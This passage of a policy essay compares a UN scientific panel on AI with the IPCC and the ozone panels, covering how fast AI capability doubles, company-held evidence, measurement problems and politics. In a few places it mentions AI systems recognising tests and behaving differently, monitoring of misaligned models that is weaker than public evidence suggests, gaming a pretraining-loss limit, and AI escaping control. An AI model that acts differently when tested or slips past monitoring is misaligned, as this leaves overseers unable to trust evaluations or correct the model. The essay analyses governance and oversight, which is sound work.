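The number of doublings that readers miss between reports is the time between reports divided by the doubling time. For a yearly report, that is about 1.7 doublings at the slower rate of one every seven months (12 ÷ 7) and 3 at the faster rate of one every four months (12 ÷ 4).

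| Interval | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| Two months (the UN panel's September brief) | 0.3–0.5 | 1.2–1.4 times |
| One year (the UN panel's main report) | 1.7–3 | 3.3–8 times |
| Six years (a typical IPCC cycle) | 10–18 | about 1,250–262,000 times |

If a system could do one hour of expert work at the start of a six-year cycle, by the end it could do about seven months of full-time work at the slower rate, or about 130 years at the faster rate. These figures are not a forecast, because they extend a trend in software tasks further than anyone can safely predict, and a system that can complete programming tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as useful or dangerous. But they show that an AI report written on the IPCC's schedule would describe systems that hardly anyone still used. A climate report remains a fair guide until the next one because the world warms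 by only 0.1 to 0.2°C over six years.

Annual reports mostly solve the problem of writing quickly enough, but they do less to speed up the use of findings after publication, which has taken much longer in climate policy. The Glasgow pact of 2021 used figures from 2018, and in 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court enforced a range of emission cuts that the IPCC had published in 2007. Twelve years would be 21 to 36 doublings in AI capability. A finding about what AI systems can do will rarely still be accurate after passing through a treaty conference and a court.

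Findings about how the industry works may last longer. One example is the UN panel's observation that developers design most of the safety tests for their own systems. Legislators could also require new tests at set intervals, much as the ozone treaty requires new reports, rather than write a fixed level of capability into law.

Short briefs are the other remedy, but they get less review. The two rounds of comments on an IPCC draft take about four months, which is between half and nearly all of a doubling period for AI. The UN panel released its brief on the Hugging Face breach unedited, which left outsiders little opportunity to catch mistakes. Even full review doesn't prevent every error. IPCC reviewers questioned the Himalayan glacier date, but the IPCC published it anyway.

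*UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), a submission from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, proposed a compromise. Each of the panel's working groups would report every six months, with extra reports on urgent topics, and would first release the text as a public preliminary draft. Critics could then correct it while it was still useful, but ministers might quote the draft and never see the correction. That risk seems worth accepting for a brief about a single incident, where there are few facts and other people can check them. It is harder to justify for broad judgements, such as how likely people are to lose control of future systems, where two more months of debate would probably improve the text more than the delay would make it outdated.

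### Evidence inside companies

The IPCC does not need the power to demand data because most of what it uses is public. Scientists can also check some of what governments report, as the ozone panels did when they found undeclared HFC-23 in the air. Outsiders can test the AI models that companies release, but they have no instrument that shows what a company is training or using internally. The UN AI Panel notes that government experts mostly receive the test results that developers choose to share.

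Outsiders have had trouble estimating even how much computing power goes into a model. In early December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on X that people often overestimate the computing power used to train the company's Claude models. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reported him saying that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) operations to train.

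This matters for policy because computing power was supposed to be easy to regulate. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so some models at the actual frontier may fall outside the definition. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter backslashN (2026) called the disclosure bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because smaller, unmonitored ones might soon be enough. Another commenter replied that Anthropic was describing most of its models, so the largest may have used more. Nobody outside the company can check this. A panel reviewing the subject in November would have relied on poor estimates, and today it would have to trust Anthropic's disclosure.

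*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, has charts that include three models the company had not released. 机器之心 noted that the newest, from November, was considerably more capable than Anthropic's best public model. A review of published research therefore starts some way behind the most capable models, however quickly it is written.

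METR's reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report show how private evidence can change a conclusion. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from the company's internal version. The section concerns models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. Their best guess was that Anthropic had been right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but examples missing from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A scientist with only the public version would have judged the monitoring too favourably without knowing it. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

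Anthropic did redact METR's next assessment, of how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could give its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

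That is a serious disagreement, and readers cannot judge for themselves who is right. METR openly listed which kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss, and said that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. A second team might therefore have interpreted it differently, and a panel that cited METR could not check whether one would. The IPCC's credibility, by contrast, depends on anyone being able to look up the studies behind a sentence in its reports.

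As a partial solution, Pouget and colleagues proposed that trusted intermediaries collect test results, usage statistics and other private data from companies, remove or combine the sensitive parts, and pass the result to scientists. Governments could require honest reporting, or encourage it by protecting companies that disclose problems from some legal consequences. National AI safety institutes could serve as the intermediaries, since some already deal with the companies.

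According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company plans its own version, in which it would host evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. This would be a real improvement, especially if the evaluators could brief the UN panel and if other companies did the same. But it would still depend on each company's permission, whereas climate scientists can measure temperatures without asking oil companies. The UN panel could not make access compulsory whatever its rules, though a legislature could.

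### Nothing like a temperature or a tonne

Climate negotiators work with two quantities, the average temperature of the planet and tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted, and scientists can convert one into the other. They turned a limit of 1.5°C into a 45% cut in emissions by 2030 and net zero around 2050, which governments could compare with their plans. AI has several candidates for a common measure, but each has a serious flaw.

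| Candidate | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Operations used to build a model | Outsiders misjudge it, and capable models may need less of it than expected |
| Benchmark score | Correct answers on a fixed test | Leading systems soon approach the maximum |
| Task length | Expert time needed for the tasks a system can complete | Mostly limited to software and research tasks |
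| Pretraining loss | How badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training | Ignores later training and differs between companies |

On one test of advanced scientific reasoning, the best models went from 36% in 2023 to about 95% in 2026, so the test can no longer distinguish a good system from a better one. The UN AI Panel also cites an index combining about 40 tests, which shows progress accelerating from 8.1 points a year before April 2024 to 15.3 points a year afterwards. But a point on the index does not correspond to any particular amount of harm, whereas each extra tonne of carbon dioxide adds a roughly known amount of warming. AI systems can also recognise when someone is testing them and may then perform differently.

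The nearest thing to a temperature goal came from the AI industry. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's pretraining loss over time. He proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on this measure and not cross them until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI. Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's figures, but pointed out that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn, among other things, to write code and solve science problems.

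The companies' figures are also hard to compare. Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the two curves can be compared, according to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. Developers could also game a limit on loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it must be possible to build an extremely capable model without using the letter Z. Such a model would presumably predict ordinary text badly, and so stay within a limit meant to rule out models that capable. They still think the proposal would do some good, though less than the alternatives they prefer.

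Measuring risk is harder still. Nuclear engineers start from a disaster, such as damage to a reactor's core, and work backwards through every combination of broken parts and human errors that could cause it. They assign a probability to each failure and combine the probabilities. This works when engineers can list the ways a machine might fail, but nobody can do so for a general-purpose AI system that millions of people use for unforeseen purposes. European guidance nevertheless tells the developers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" methods for modelling risk, without defining them. Jackson, Raman and colleagues reviewed the available methods and held a workshop with 22 experts for *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), and found no consensus on which methods are state of the art.

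In one proposal, analysts choose particular scenarios and estimate how likely and how harmful each would be. In a second, they build a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked events in which the chance of a later step, such as stealing data, depends on an earlier one, such as breaking into a computer. Analysts can update the network as test results and incidents come in, but they have to get many of the starting probabilities from experts, who find it hard to give reliable ones.

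Researchers disagree about what could happen in the case of the largest AI risks, as well as about the numerical estimates. This disagreement is deeper than most in climate science. Climate scientists argued for decades about how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause, but they were all estimating the same quantity, and more data eventually narrowed the range. AI researchers might have no comparable series of measurements before a loss of control happened.

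Without an agreed unit, governments cannot set a collective target, add up their pledges or review progress as they do for climate in the global stocktake. Judges could not repeat the reasoning in Urgenda, which relied on a percentage cut in emissions. The threshold experiments also suggest that governments would struggle to coordinate around a danger line that nobody can locate.

Part of this gap looks fixable. The Kyoto Protocol's formula for converting methane into its carbon dioxide equivalent was a convention that governments agreed to use, and AI could have useful conventions too, provided they cover something narrower than "capability" or "risk". Anthropic has begun to report how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it allocates its computing power. If every company measured these in the same way, outsiders could follow the trends. A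 panel could write the methods, as the IPCC already does for counting countries' emissions. To allow this, governments would probably have to extend the UN panel's mandate, which is to synthesise existing research.

### Politics

IPCC reports go to a treaty conference that meets every year and needs figures for its decisions. According to the page for the *Preliminary Report* of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the panel's next annual report will go to the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027. Ministers will discuss it there, but they have no AI treaty to amend.

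The lack of a treaty does not necessarily prevent the AI panel from shaping policy. Governments also founded the IPCC before any climate treaty existed, but they soon asked it to suggest elements for one. They have not given the AI panel a comparable task.

The harder problem is that governments want to be ahead in AI. A country that cuts its emissions pays for a benefit that the whole world shares, while one that slows its AI developers may also lose income, military strength and influence to a rival. Pouget and colleagues thought AI was more entangled with geopolitical tensions than climate change is. The UN AI Panel observes that having computing power within a country's borders increasingly matters for its leverage and national security.

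This rivalry worsens the shortage of evidence. Some officials would see proof that a model could help attack a power grid as a warning, and others would see it as a reason to want the model, so states, like companies, have reasons to keep test results secret. The UN panel's mandate also excludes military uses of AI, so the panel cannot assess one of the main reasons for the rivalry.

National positions can also change quickly, as the American one did between 2023 and 2025, although the evidence of risk had not weakened. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) contrasts two American vice presidents. At the 2023 summit in Britain, Kamala Harris called for attention to the full range of AI risks. In Paris in 2025, JD Vance told his audience, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety".

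Small island states have been the most persistent users of IPCC reports, because they have much to lose from climate change and little other power. It is unclear who would use an AI panel's reports in the same way. Many poorer countries worry at least as much about missing the benefits of AI as about its dangers. According to figures from the UN's trade and development agency, cited by the UN AI Panel, 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions of how to govern AI. These countries may make good use of findings about access, languages and skills, but they have less reason to campaign for limits on the most advanced models, which few of them expect to build.

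A better-designed panel would not create a treaty or end the rivalry between the United States and China, but governments can give themselves a duty to respond without a treaty. A parliament could require its regulator to consider the panel's latest report whenever it reviews its AI rules, and to explain any decision to disregard it. The European Union or California could adopt such a rule on its own. The rule would reproduce the most useful part of the ozone arrangement on a small scale, though it would bind only jurisdictions already willing to listen to the panel.

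### Where AI may be easier

AI resembles ozone more than climate in that a few companies matter a great deal. Companies produced 91% of the notable AI models of 2025, by the count the UN AI Panel uses. American institutions produced 59 of these models, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. The supply of advanced chips is even more concentrated. At several stages one company has at least 80% of the world market, including ASML for the most advanced machines that print chips, TSMC for manufacturing and Nvidia for design. Governments acting on a panel's findings would have far fewer firms to deal with than they do over emissions, which come from almost every business and household.

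Some leaders of these companies are also asking for common limits, as DuPont did with CFCs in 1988. But CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business, and it expected to sell the substitutes. Anthropic and OpenAI sell little apart from AI. The leading AI developers' combined revenue has risen from about $2 billion a year in 2023 to more than $70 billion, and they have no substitute product that would make a limit profitable. These leaders may therefore withdraw their support the first time a limit would cost their companies a lot of money.

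The concentration of frontier AI development may not last. If frontier models need less computing power than outsiders thought, more organisations can afford to build them. Some developers also publish their models for anyone to download. Users can then remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Ozone negotiators did not face this problem, because CFCs were made in factories, which people could not copy for free.

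Two other differences make advice on AI quicker to act on and to test. A coal power station built today may run for forty years, and cutting emissions has little measurable effect on temperature for a long time. A company can change the AI model it runs on its own servers within weeks, and testers can soon see whether the change worked. Advice on AI can therefore prove right or wrong while the people who gave it are still on the panel.

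Some safety rules also benefit a country that acts alone. A government that forces companies to fix chatbots that encourage suicidal users protects its own residents whether or not its neighbours follow. The United States was in a similar position in 1988, when it stood to gain from cutting CFCs even if no other country did. This reasoning does not hold for an engineered pandemic or an AI system that escapes control, because neither would stop at a border. If the panels change policy soon, it will more likely be on harms to consumers and children than on the catastrophic risks that have brought them the most attention.

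### One body or several

Pouget and colleagues expected no single panel to overcome all these difficulties. Of the two bodies they recommended, the faster one, under independent scientists, needed a permanent home. They compared three candidates and stressed that their ratings were only a starting point:

| Possible host | Competent | Independent | Able to withstand disputes | Globally inclusive |
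|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of national AI safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

The safety institutes know the technology best but belong mainly to rich countries on friendly terms with each other. The OECD has long experience of annual expert reports, but China is not a member. The International Science Council, an association of scientific bodies, could more easily avoid diplomatic quarrels but often has to raise money project by project.

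The two bodies could share some experts, hold joint events and sign an agreement on how the UN would use the scientists' findings. Pouget and colleagues warned against tying them too closely, because a delay or political fight in one could then damage the other. They also gave the example of the 2006 Stern Review on the economics of climate change, which the British government commissioned. UN bodies took it up without a formal tie because it was useful.

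The UN panel also works quickly and independently, so nobody is producing a slower report that governments help to write. Pouget and colleagues warned that a purely scientific UN process might say too little about AI's risks and still lack the legitimacy that comes from involving governments. The worry about saying too little looks mistaken, since critics complain that the panel says too much about catastrophic risk. The worry about legitimacy has more support, because the United States rejects the panel outright and no government has accepted the panel's findings as its own.

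The UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation, set up in 1955, is a better comparison than the IPCC. Governments supply it with data and comment on its drafts, but they do not approve the text. The committee leaves standards to others. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025) credits it with shaping radiation safety around the world because regulators such as the International Atomic Energy Agency use its findings. Pouget and colleagues doubted that this model would suit AI, since radiation science is fairly stable and has lower economic stakes. There is also no international AI agency to turn the UN panel's findings into standards.

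Bommasani distinguishes producing evidence, summarising it and reaching agreement on what it means, and argues that nobody does the last of these for AI policy. He regards the International AI Safety Report as the best summary available but thinks writing it is already enough work, so he would give the task of reaching agreement to researchers through NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, which had more than 16,000 participants in 2024. He would borrow several practices from the IPCC, including wide calls for experts, repeated discussion instead of votes, fixed terms for uncertainty and a record of dissent.

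NeurIPS could reach many more researchers than a panel of 40, and no government could veto its conclusions. Its independence from industry is less clear, because technology companies fund much of the conference and send many of its participants. Bommasani thinks conflict-of-interest rules can handle this. Others worry more about its narrow expertise. Velasco and colleagues want panels on AI to combine technical knowledge with social science and local experience, and a conference of computer scientists has no special authority on unemployment or elections. NeurIPS would also give governments no sense of ownership.

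The proposals conflict over whether having several bodies is an advantage. Bommasani argues that parallel efforts can harm the search for consensus by splitting it up, whereas Pouget and colleagues rely on the bodies dividing the work. Two independent summaries of the same evidence let readers notice what one of them missed, but if two bodies issued rival statements of "the scientific consensus", every government could pick the one it liked. The present arrangement gets less than it could from either approach, because Bengio both chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel.

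### Could a panel entrench one view?

A different objection to all of these bodies is that experts who announce a consensus while a field is still young may fix one school's assumptions in policy and make it harder for others to get a hearing. Velasco and colleagues favour scientific panels, but their account explains the danger. They draw on the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who described how a field moves from many competing theories to a shared framework. That framework influences which questions researchers ask and which methods they accept, but later evidence can overturn it, and policies based on it can then quickly become outdated. Velasco and colleagues also hold that scientists have not yet agreed on what AI is or what it will do, which places the field near the start of Kuhn's sequence.

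The objection has a precedent at the IPCC, where a small group of researchers produced much of the modelling in the mitigation reports. Critics still argue about how this affected climate policy. Only a few companies have full access to the most advanced AI systems, so research on those systems could become just as concentrated. Tucker and colleagues have already asked whether the UN panel's emphasis on catastrophic risks reflects the interests of some of its best-known members.

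Abolishing the panels would not give governments neutral advice, because they would then hear mainly from AI developers, who design most of the safety tests, decide what to publish and set their own thresholds for stopping. A panel whose members serve three-year terms is easier to challenge and replace than the developers are.

The UN panel could also reduce the danger by reporting its disagreements more precisely. Readers of its preliminary report can't tell whether two members or nineteen doubted a finding. The panel was more informative on jobs. It cited both American data, in which employment of young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by roughly 15% relative to others, and Danish data, which showed almost no effect, and it left the question open. If its 2027 report also gave the spread of members' views on loss of control, governments could see how widely members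 agree with its gravest warning.
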